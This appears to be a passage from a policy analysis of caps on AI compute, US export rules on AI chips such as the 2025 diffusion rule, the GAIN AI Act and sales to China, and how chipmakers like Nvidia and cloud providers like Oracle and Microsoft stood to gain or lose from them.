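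The cloud providers' revenue depends on the whole stock of chips. If rents fall in line with chip prices, their revenue rises by about 7% over the year (1.5/1.4). Without the cap, it would also have risen by 114%, so they lose most of that growth, but their business doesn't shrink.

With these inputs, chip revenue falls in the first year under any cap below about 1.83, while cloud revenue falls only under a cap below 1.4. Under a cap between those two levels, chipmakers' revenue would fall while their largest customers' revenue still grew.

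Chip revenue drops only once. If the cap stays at 1.5, chip revenue and cloud revenue both grow by about 7% each year from the second year onward. But chipmakers would be growing from a much lower level, with supply chains built for a market more than three times as large. Nvidia's existing commitments to buy parts would make the first year especially painful.

All of these inputs are illustrative. Epoch AI's estimates give an idea of how realistic they are.

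| Input | Illustration | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of the stock without a cap | 3 times | About 3 times in 2025 |
| Yearly growth of purchases without a cap | 3 times | About 2.5 times since 2024 |
| Yearly growth in compute per dollar | 1.4 times | 1.49 times since 2023 |
| Share of the old stock retired each year | 20% | None given |

With Epoch AI's figures for purchases and compute per dollar, chip revenue would rise by 68% without a cap. This seems consistent with capital spending by the largest data-centre companies, which has been growing by 70% a year. Under a cap of 1.5, chip revenue would fall by 36% and cloud revenue would hardly change.

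The assumed retirement rate is probably too high for the present. When the stock of chips triples every year, at least two thirds of them are less than a year old, and few of those are due for retirement. With no retirement, chip revenue in the original illustration would fall by 46% instead of 32%. However, a cap might encourage early replacement. If it limited the number of chips instead of their computing power, operators could keep adding computing power by replacing old chips with faster ones, and chipmakers would still sell many replacements.

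The calculation also assumes that the cap doesn't affect prices, which is doubtful for a limit on supply. Any increase in rents would mostly benefit whoever already owns chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024.

Some proposed caps on total compute are so loose that they would hardly affect chipmakers. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project describes Plan A, an international plan that includes tradable permits for producing compute and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a limit of fourfold growth a year and an American ceiling for 2032 equivalent to 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s worldwide, so the American ceiling alone would be about 250 times that total.

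A fourfold limit is also looser than the current growth in chip sales, which is about 2.5 times a year. It restricts producers in the scenario only because demand is so intense by then. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe a stricter limit of one doubling a year. If G is 2 in the illustration, chip revenue still rises by 17% in the first year.

Plan A slows AI mainly by holding back software, so it lets hardware grow substantially. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 under the plan, and about 100-fold again by 2040. Forethought worries that if the agreement broke down, the extra hardware would make an intelligence explosion much faster. It leans towards having governments ban new compute and new chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Both plans would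 slow AI, but Plan A would give Nvidia and TSMC an enormous market, while Forethought's alternative would end their growth.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes compute permits to encourage efficiency, arguing that the industry's reliance on scale has pushed out academics and smaller companies and used too much energy. If developers responded by getting the same results from less compute, suppliers could lose sales even though the rule wasn't meant to slow AI.

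A ban on new data centres works more slowly than a cap on installed compute. A very large data centre takes about two years to build, so if the ban exempts projects already under way, operators can keep filling new buildings with chips for about two years. After that, they can still replace old chips with ones that do more computing for the same power. Chipmakers would keep those sales, but construction firms would have no new data centres to build. A local ban may do even less, because developers can rent computing from a data centre in another state or country.

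According to felipecalerof, the problem with such bans is that they restrict the use of AI as much as its development, and even affect specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An allocation cap lets those uses continue, so it also costs suppliers much less.

### A cap on frontier training alone

A growth cap on frontier training would apply to only a share s of the compute stock K at the start of the year. Suppose that training and all other uses would each have tripled over the year without the cap. If the cap limits training to a factor of 1.5, training ends the year with 1.5sK of compute instead of 3sK. The remaining 1.5sK either goes to other users or goes unsold.

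Purchases are (2.2 − 1.5s)K if nobody else wants those chips, and stay at 2.2K if the chips are used for inference instead. The table's low share of 4% roughly matches the earlier estimate for final training runs, and its high share of 25% roughly matches all research and development at the five best-resourced developers. Both shares are illustrative and are based partly on Epoch AI's tentative estimate of those developers' total compute.

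| Rule | Purchases | Chip revenue | Cloud revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 2.20K | +114% | +114% |
| All compute capped at 1.5 | 0.70K | −32% | +7% |
| Training capped, 4% share, spare chips unsold | 2.14K | +108% | +110% |
| Training capped, 25% share, spare chips unsold | 1.83K | +78% | +88% |
| Training capped, either share, inference takes the chips | 2.20K | +114% | +114% |

A cap on final training runs alone would barely affect a chipmaker. Even if the cap covered all research and every spare chip went unsold, the chipmaker's revenue would still rise by 78%. The last row is probably the most realistic while customers are queuing for compute.

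The loss is larger if training would otherwise have grown faster than the rest of the stock. With fivefold growth, the trend for frontier training runs, the cap would remove 3.5sK of demand instead of 1.5sK. If those chips went unsold, chip revenue would rise by 101% at the low share and 29% at the high share. These figures probably overstate the loss, because some of the fivefold growth has come from running the same chips for longer.

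The high share could also become too low. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If they still used half of their compute for research then, a cap on research would cover 40% of the world's compute, and other customers would find it much harder to absorb what the developers gave up.

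None of these figures accounts for customers buying less computing because models improve more slowly. Suppose that final training runs use 4% of the stock, and that all other uses grow by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3 because new models are less impressive. Suppliers would then lose another 0.48K of purchases, eight times the 0.06K they lose directly from training, and chip revenue would rise by 62% instead of 108%. As felipecalerof points out, weaker demand could also slow improvements in chips over several years, because chipmakers learn by producing at scale. A supplier deciding whether to fight a growth cap would therefore need to know how much its customers' demand for computing would still grow if models improved more slowly.

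## The AI diffusion rule of 2025 and the firms that fought it

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government issued the broadest limit on AI compute any government had yet written. The AI diffusion rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and where American cloud providers could install their own. The next administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply. By then, chipmakers and cloud providers had publicly raised different objections to it.

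The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the rule. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS argued that better models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. It also expected large benefits from AI in the right hands, so it wanted the biggest clusters of chips, and the models trained on them, to stay in places where theft and misuse were less likely.

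### How the rule worked

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed that requirement by different amounts for three groups of countries, which commentators call tiers. The legal text, available as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), puts the United States and 18 allies in the top tier, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and much of western Europe. Companies based in those countries could install as many chips there as they liked. The bottom tier consisted of China, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo, for which BIS would normally refuse a licence. All other countries were in the middle tier, including Switzerland, Israel, India and Yemen.

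BIS counted chips by total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each middle-tier country could receive up to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, from 2025 to 2027. The table converts the rule's other limits to H100s.

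| Route to buying chips in the middle tier | Limit |
|---|---|
| Small orders, without a licence | 1,700 H100s per buyer per year |
| Ordinary licences | 50,000 H100s per country in total up to the end of 2027, or up to 100,000 if its government gave security assurances |
| Approval as a national operator | 100,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 |
| Approval as a universal operator | A share of the company's own computing power |

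The country cap allowed fewer of the newer chips, because each one used up more of it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by Barath Harithas of the Washington think tank CSIS, converts 50,000 H100s into about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At 72 chips to a rack, a country could have had 183 racks, which draw about 24 megawatts. The largest data centres need more than 40 times as much power. By the end of 2025, the cap equalled about 0.25% of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold.

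But chips that went to approved operators did not count against the cap, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A company based in the top tier could apply once to become a universal operator and then build in any country outside the bottom tier, after giving BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in the middle tier, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

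National operators could be based in middle-tier countries. They needed separate approval for each country, as well as an arrangement between that country's government and the U.S. government. Both kinds of operator had to meet strict security standards and stop relying on advanced AI chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that sending the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations abroad would require a licence, unless the developer had published them. The rule also exempted unpublished models weaker than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Approved cloud providers needed permission to train a controlled model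 in a middle-tier country, or to train one anywhere for a developer based there. They could still let customers in those countries run models remotely.

### A data centre in Malaysia

An American cloud provider might own chips equivalent to a million H100s, all in top-tier countries, and want to build a data centre for another 100,000 in Malaysia, a middle-tier country. Ordinary licences wouldn't be enough, because they would allow only 50,000 for the whole country, and other buyers would want some of those.

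The provider would therefore apply to become a universal operator. If it installed x chips in Malaysia and bought no others, the 7% limit would require

x ≤ 0.07 × (1,000,000 + x)

which allows about 75,000. To fill the data centre, it would need a worldwide total of 100,000 ÷ 0.07, or about 1.43 million. It would have to buy about 330,000 additional chips for other countries, and put enough of them in the United States to keep half of its total there. In general, a company needed about 13 chips elsewhere for each one in a given middle-tier country.

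A provider with three million chips could have filled the same building immediately. The 7% limit was a problem for providers with smaller fleets and a large project in one country, and Oracle was the clearest example. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, and CSIS expected that this would probably put it over the limit. By contrast, a Malaysian company with national approval could have installed nearly 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025, regardless of what it owned elsewhere.

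### Ordinary goods and Chinese competitors

In a January 2025 statement, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, argued that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs and consumer hardware". He called the rule a "regulatory morass", drafted in secret, that would weaken American competitiveness without improving security.

The gaming claim is misleading. The rule included a licence exception for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so Nvidia could have kept selling gaming cards to countries in the top and middle tiers. The exception for small orders would have covered most universities and hospitals. The Biden White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were below the exception's 1,700-chip limit.

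Oracle had a better version of the same objection. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, published three increasingly angry blog posts about the rule. In the second, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025), he argued that chips had become a standard part of commercial cloud services, which banks use to detect fraud and hospitals use to improve care. He accepted that the government should control chips used for weapons or the most advanced models. But he thought it could watch the few data centres big enough to train such models, since they use too much power to hide.

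BIS would reply that the same chips can serve a bank today and train a model next year. That justifies some control over large clusters, but not the percentages. In his third post, *America Last?*, Glueck (2025) pointed out that a company could send more chips to Malaysia simply by using more of them for games in the United States. If 100,000 chips in Malaysia are dangerous, they are just as dangerous when their owner has two million at home. The percentages make more sense as a way to keep most AI computing in the United States, which was another of the rule's purposes.

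Both companies also warned that customers would turn to China. In his first post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) argued that a country denied Nvidia's chips could get the same result by connecting more of the weaker ones. Huawei had won much of Africa's telecoms business with cheap, subsidised equipment, and he expected it to do the same with AI. The American chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), warned that the rule would hand strategic markets to competitors. SEMI, which represents suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, also objected to the rule.

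China didn't have the chips to do this in 2025. CSIS puts Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations a second, against 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip of the time. It also cites a projection that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of the year. At the 910B's speed, they would match 224,000 to 320,000 of Nvidia's chips (somewhat more if many were the faster 910C), while American companies expected to install 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the research organisation RAND and one of the rule's best-known defenders, argued that Chinese chipmakers could not even meet domestic demand.

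The Trump administration's estimate was even lower. In June 2025, a month after it abandoned the rule, its head of export controls told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would stay in China.

The warning is more convincing for the 2030s. Production can expand, and a guaranteed market abroad would help pay for it, as Glueck argued. The rule's defenders were betting that middle-tier countries would commit to American technology before that happened, and requiring approved operators to give up Chinese AI chips was meant to make the commitment last. Harithas thought some countries might instead work together on adequate chips of their own, in which case American suppliers would lose sales without Huawei benefiting.

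### Offended allies and unworkable paperwork

Defenders found the list of countries harder to justify. Poland and the Baltic states had strongly supported American security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the rule put all four in the middle tier. Portugal and Greece, both NATO members, were also in that tier. An earlier draft had included Poland and Switzerland among the trusted countries, and Glueck asked what either had done to be dropped within weeks.

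Microsoft's main complaint was about the rule's effect on foreign customers. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in February 2025 that customers in countries such as Poland, India and Israel now doubted whether they could rely on American suppliers. He wanted the government to remove the rule's numerical caps and keep its security standards.

The rule offered middle-tier countries ways to get more chips, through government assurances and approved operators. CSIS notes that some of them would have found chips easier to buy than before, because parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any purchase. Anthropic, which supported the rule, proposed in April 2025 that middle-tier countries with secure data centres should be able to get more chips through agreements with Washington. That would have solved the practical problem, but these countries would still have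 been insulted at being treated as less trustworthy than their neighbours.

The complaint about paperwork was stronger for some firms than for others. An approved operator had to count its chips at every site twice a year, keep records for five years and hire outside auditors. Its data centres needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and the server rooms could have no windows.

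They also had to meet requirements based on FedRAMP High, a standard for sensitive American government data. Glueck claimed that no data centre outside the United States could comply, because part of the standard requires data centres to be under American jurisdiction. This reading is probably too literal, since the rule required security "consistent with" FedRAMP High and its purpose was to approve data centres abroad. The cost of refitting thousands of ordinary commercial data centres was a more serious problem, and BIS had not consulted the industry before it issued the rule.

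On the day the rule came out, Smith said Microsoft could comply with the security standards it set. Much of the work was already routine for the largest cloud providers, so the paperwork would have been a much heavier burden for their smaller competitors and for companies in the middle tier. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, made this point in the title of its analysis, which included the phrase "Microsoft Regulatory Capture, Oracle Tears".

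Anthropic asked BIS to require licences for smaller orders, because smugglers could divide a large purchase into many small ones. Unlike a chipmaker, Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so a rule that kept chips in friendly countries could help it even if total chip sales fell.

### Lost sales and lost locations

Nvidia and Oracle used many of the same arguments, but the rule threatened different parts of their businesses. Nvidia profits from selling chips wherever they are used, so it stood to lose sales if a government fund in the Gulf or a telecoms company in India couldn't buy as many as it wanted.

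The rule could have hurt Oracle even if global chip sales had stayed the same. Cloud providers choose locations for their power supply, network connections and closeness to customers, as Glueck pointed out, and some customers need their data to stay in their own country. A provider forced to build in Australia instead of Malaysia might pay more for land and electricity, lose local customers and have to abandon a half-finished project. Microsoft's proposal to remove the caps but keep the security standards fits this pattern, because it would have let Microsoft build where it liked while smaller rivals still struggled to qualify.

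Glueck also wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. That can't be right if it refers to the number of chips. According to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS, the top tier already had more than 75% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. The rest presumably included China, which earlier rules already restricted. Even a complete ban on sales to the middle tier would have removed less than a quarter of the market. The 80% is closer to the middle tier's share of the world's countries, 143 out of about 185 by Glueck's own count.

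The actual loss would have been much smaller, and for a while perhaps zero. Suppose the middle tier would have bought 20% of all AI chips and the rule blocked half of those purchases. If Nvidia had found no other buyers for that 10%, it would have lost about a tenth of its operating profit. But chips were scarce in 2025, so it would probably have sold the blocked chips to buyers in the top tier.

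Many new data centres in Malaysia belonged to developers who had borrowed heavily and needed tenants quickly. CSIS expected those who couldn't obtain chips themselves to rent their space to approved American cloud providers, so some chips would still have ended up in the same buildings. The 7% limit also rewarded providers for expanding at home, since each chip they added there let them place more abroad.

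The main reason to doubt this is that some middle-tier countries had power available sooner than the United States. In Brazil, one company planned an enormous AI campus next to a substation with three gigawatts of unused capacity. If power in the top tier had become scarcer than chips, the rule would have left some chips with no data centre to go in, and Nvidia's sales would have fallen. But the top tier also had sites outside the United States. Nine of the 18 allies each had more than a gigawatt of AI data centres planned, and Australia had about three gigawatts.

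Nvidia's opposition was still reasonable. The caps ran until the end of 2027, and nobody knew how long the shortage would last. The rule also steered foreign demand towards the largest American cloud providers, which bargain hard over prices and in several cases design competing chips. Nvidia would rather sell to hundreds of governments and companies than to four or five large cloud providers. Its strong opposition therefore doesn't show that the rule would have reduced the world's total compute.

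### The rescission

BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have held back American innovation, burdened companies with regulation and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes BIS calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promising a much simpler replacement.

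These are close to the companies' own objections, although that alone doesn't show that lobbying caused the decision. The outcome wasn't obvious in advance. Harithas had thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule, because the caps would be useful in negotiations with other countries.

The rule remained in the regulations for 18 months after the announcement, but BIS declined to enforce it, and companies had to judge the risk of ignoring it. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to determine whether the press release was itself a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reported. If it was, the administration would have had to submit it to Congress.

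The administration's first alternative promoted exports instead of limiting them. An executive order in July 2025 set up a programme to help American companies sell complete packages of chips, models and applications abroad. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* calls the programme an alternative to the diffusion rule in some ways, but questions whether suppliers would be enthusiastic, because they seldom build hardware for one specific application.

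### Worldwide licences return, briefly

By March 2026, Commerce had drafted a rule that would again require American permission for nearly all exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026). The draft was broader than the diffusion rule in some ways and looser in others. According to Capital Brief, shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would go through a fairly simple review. The diffusion rule had exempted shipments completely, but only up to about 450 GB300s a year.

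Larger clusters would need advance approval, and American officials might visit the sites. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, that country's government would have to make security commitments and invest in American AI. On these conditions, the draft would have allowed much larger projects than the diffusion rule, under which a national operator could have had only about 84,000 GB300s by 2027. Commerce denied that it was bringing back the Biden rule, and Tom's Hardware notes that the earlier rule had never required anyone to invest in the United States.

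A price is probably better for a chipmaker than a cap, because a rich buyer can pay it and the sale goes ahead. But the draft would also have given Washington a say over sales to close allies, which the diffusion rule had left mostly alone. The draft didn't last long enough to test how suppliers would respond. Commerce withdrew it on 13 March, about a week after the first reports, and an official described the discussions as preliminary (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026).

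BIS formally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026 as part of another rule. It announced the new rule as a measure to stop Chinese companies from using American chips remotely through data centres in other countries, and did not mention the repeal in the announcement (BIS, 2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the new rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive.

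According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed the diffusion rule's country caps, operator approvals and control on model weights. It kept an exception for companies that manufacture chips and its authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, wherever they are going. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, by the investment writer Gayed (2026), less precisely describes the repeal as complete.

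The new rule took effect on 19 November. It restores the older licence requirements for China, parts of the Middle East and other countries, and adds new ones for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to buyers in those five countries don't need a licence if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports them.

The cloud provider in the earlier example could now fill its Malaysian data centre without a licence, however few chips it owned elsewhere, but a Malaysian company would have to apply for a licence to get the same chips. American cloud providers have therefore got most of what they asked for in 2025. Nvidia is free of the caps, but it once again needs permission to sell to local buyers in some of the fastest-growing markets. Sales to those buyers would make it less dependent on the big cloud providers.

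A new rule, however, restricts cloud providers with Chinese customers. Exporters now need a licence for chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China. That is about 200 GB300s, or fewer than three racks. Before the rule, CSIS cited an expectation that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and companies can send comments to BIS until 19 January 2027.

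## Sales to China, priority for American buyers and the inquiry into Nvidia

The American government has limited sales of AI chips to China since 2022. These limits took effect and cost Nvidia billions of dollars, so Nvidia's response to them is better evidence of how a chipmaker behaves under limits on compute than its response to the diffusion rule, which never took effect.

### Chips built to fit the rules

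In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. The rule covered chips with a TPP (the measure the diffusion rule later used) of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the usual chip for training, had a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November, Nvidia had a version for China called the A800, which was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later made the H800, a similarly slowed version of the H100.

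Training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slower connections between chips make training less efficient. Good engineers can work around much of the loss. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1's base model on about 2,000 H800s.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for some weaker chips with high performance for their area. The new rule also covered companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 at which a further restriction would have applied.

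The H20 had only 15% of the H100's TPP, but it could read from its memory about 20% faster. Training depends mostly on how fast a chip does arithmetic, while the speed of inference, the work of answering users, often depends on how fast the chip can read the model from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for inference, and Chinese companies bought it in large numbers.

Nvidia's revenue from China was about $17 billion in the year to January 2025, up from $7 billion three years earlier, before the controls. China's share of its total revenue fell from 26% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster. Nvidia probably lost some Chinese sales because of the controls, but it kept its revenue there growing by designing products to fit just under each threshold.

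### The H20 halt and the H200 terms

In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia had already made or ordered many of them. It first estimated that the decision would cost up to $5.5 billion, but eventually recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, after finding other uses for some materials. Without the charge, its operating profit for the quarter would have been about a fifth higher. It also could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose $8 billion of sales in the next.

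A chip barred from one country can be hard to sell in another. Customers elsewhere were short of chips in 2025, but few wanted the H20, which Nvidia had deliberately made slow at arithmetic. Nvidia found only one customer outside China, which bought about $650 million of H20s. Factory capacity is easier to redirect than finished stock, and Nvidia's total revenue rose in the following quarter despite $8 billion in lost sales. A chipmaker should therefore object much more to a sudden limit than to one that gives it a year to change its orders.

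Huang campaigned for a reversal, telling analysts in May 2025 that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition would only strengthen them abroad. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips.

By then, however, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20. China's internet regulator had also summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden ways to track or disable it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

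In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. ABC News reports that he called this payment a tariff. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 but is a generation older than Blackwell, the family of chips that includes the GB200 and GB300. In January 2026, BIS began considering licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case, subject to conditions on security and supply. Exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders, and they could ship no more than half as much of each product to China as to American customers.

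The 25% payment on sales to China gives Nvidia a reason to favour American buyers in a shortage, even without a rule that puts them first. At Nvidia's recent gross margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to produce, leaving $75. If the chip goes to China, the government takes $25 of the price and Nvidia keeps $50, which is still a good profit if nobody else wants the chip. But if an American customer would pay $100 for it, Nvidia would earn more by selling it at home unless the Chinese customer offered about $133 or more.

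By December 2026, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China under licence and had told investors not to expect any revenue from the country, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, or about 2% of its revenue. China's share of its revenue has fallen from 26% to about 2% in less than five years, while Nvidia's total quarterly revenue has grown about 15-fold.

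### The GAIN AI Act

While Nvidia was trying to reopen the Chinese market, some senators wanted American buyers to come first. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, were the best-known supporters of the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate included in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025. It covered advanced chips going to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. A sale would have gone like this:

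1. The chipmaker gives American buyers the first chance to take the chips.
2. If they decline, it applies to the Commerce Department for an export licence.
3. It certifies that it has no backlog of American orders, that the export won't create one, and that the foreign buyer isn't getting a better price or better terms.
4. If it can't certify all of this, the department refuses the licence.

The act's effect would have depended largely on what counted as a backlog. Nvidia's customers order many months ahead, so it nearly always has unfilled American orders. If those counted, the act would in effect have banned sales of advanced chips to China for as long as the AI boom lasted. American companies that compete with Chinese ones could also have placed extra orders to prolong the backlog.

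Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". In December 2025, Huang told reporters that the bill would be even worse for the United States than the diffusion rule.

Nvidia's claim is hard to reconcile with its own account of the market. If supply limits sales, as Huang said in August 2026, an American customer could usually have bought a chip that went abroad. The exception is stock like the unsold H20s, which American customers didn't want. But making more H20s would have used memory and factory time that could have gone into faster chips.

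Some of Nvidia's largest customers took the other side. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the act, and that officials in Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff they did too. Both companies depend on Nvidia for much of their hardware, yet they wanted Congress to restrict its sales.

They had good reason to, because a place in the queue for chips is valuable. Nvidia charges less than its most eager customers would pay, or there would be no queue. Suppose it can make 100 racks in a year, while American customers want 110 and Chinese customers want 10. Without the act, it might send 90 to the Americans and 10 to China. Under the act, all 100 would go to the Americans, and Nvidia would still sell the same number at the same price.

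The American cloud providers, however, get 10 more racks. At the lowest rent Carpinelli and colleagues found, a rack brings in about $6.4 million a year after running costs. If the providers would otherwise have waited six months for those 10 racks, the act is worth about $32 million to them. It also keeps the racks away from Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba, which compete with Amazon and Microsoft in other countries.

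In this example, Nvidia starts to lose sales only when the shortage ends. Suppose American customers want just 80 racks the next year, and Chinese customers still want 10. Nvidia could now supply all 90. But if a few American orders for later delivery still count as a backlog, it can sell only 80, or 11% less. Chinese customers who had to wait may have moved to Huawei by then, and writing software for Huawei's chips would make them less likely to come back. As under the diffusion rule, Nvidia would also depend more on a few large American buyers.

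The cloud providers were short of chips, and the act would have given them more. Their support for it therefore doesn't suggest that they would welcome other limits, such as a rule that reduced the amount of computing they could rent out.

Congress left the act out of the final defence bill in December 2025, after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. The conditions that BIS attached to H200 licences a month later shared the act's main idea of protecting American orders, but they applied only to chips that China could not otherwise have bought.

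### Checking where chips are

Export limits do little if buyers can quietly move the chips afterwards. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location.

One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so if the reply takes t milliseconds,

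distance in kilometres ≤ 100 × t

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within five milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may just be busy, and a chip that isn't connected to the internet won't reply at all. The check also can't detect when a Chinese company rents a chip in Singapore and uses it over the internet.

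Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors, because hackers would eventually find and use them. This is a good argument against letting a government switch chips off remotely, but a much weaker one against a timing check, which only has to show roughly where a chip is.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason for objecting. When the Chinese regulator questioned the company about the H20, American lawmakers were openly discussing ways to track Nvidia's chips. A foreign customer who thinks a chip sends information to the US government may prefer a competitor's, even a slower one.

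Stopping smuggling would also reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, since the company earns the same from a chip even if it is later smuggled. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, the central estimate comes to about $4 billion, or only 3% to 4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for that year. During a shortage, other customers would have bought most of those chips anyway.

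By the end of 2025, Nvidia was offering optional software that could show where its chips were running. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that this software can track chips for audits by the American government.

Fleet Intelligence tracks more than 100,000 chips, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. Even if 100,000 of them were GB300s, they would equal about 380,000 H100s, or less than 2% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The new requirement should increase the number of chips tracked, but it doesn't cover every foreign buyer.

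### The 2027 defence bill

Supporters of stricter controls tried again in July 2026, when Senator Banks got another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*). Lawmakers added three measures aimed at China, including this one, and the Chinese government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

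| Bill | What it would do | Who would lose sales | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American buyers ahead of those in arms-embargoed countries | Chip designers, mainly after a shortage ends | Left out of the 2026 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months | Chip designers, and cloud providers with Chinese customers | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
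| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips | Sellers whose customers refuse tracking | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China | Toolmakers such as ASML | Agreed for the 2027 defence bill |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips and includes a provision against Chinese companies using American chips remotely in foreign data centres. Cloud providers had nothing to lose from the GAIN AI Act, but they could lose customers because of this provision.

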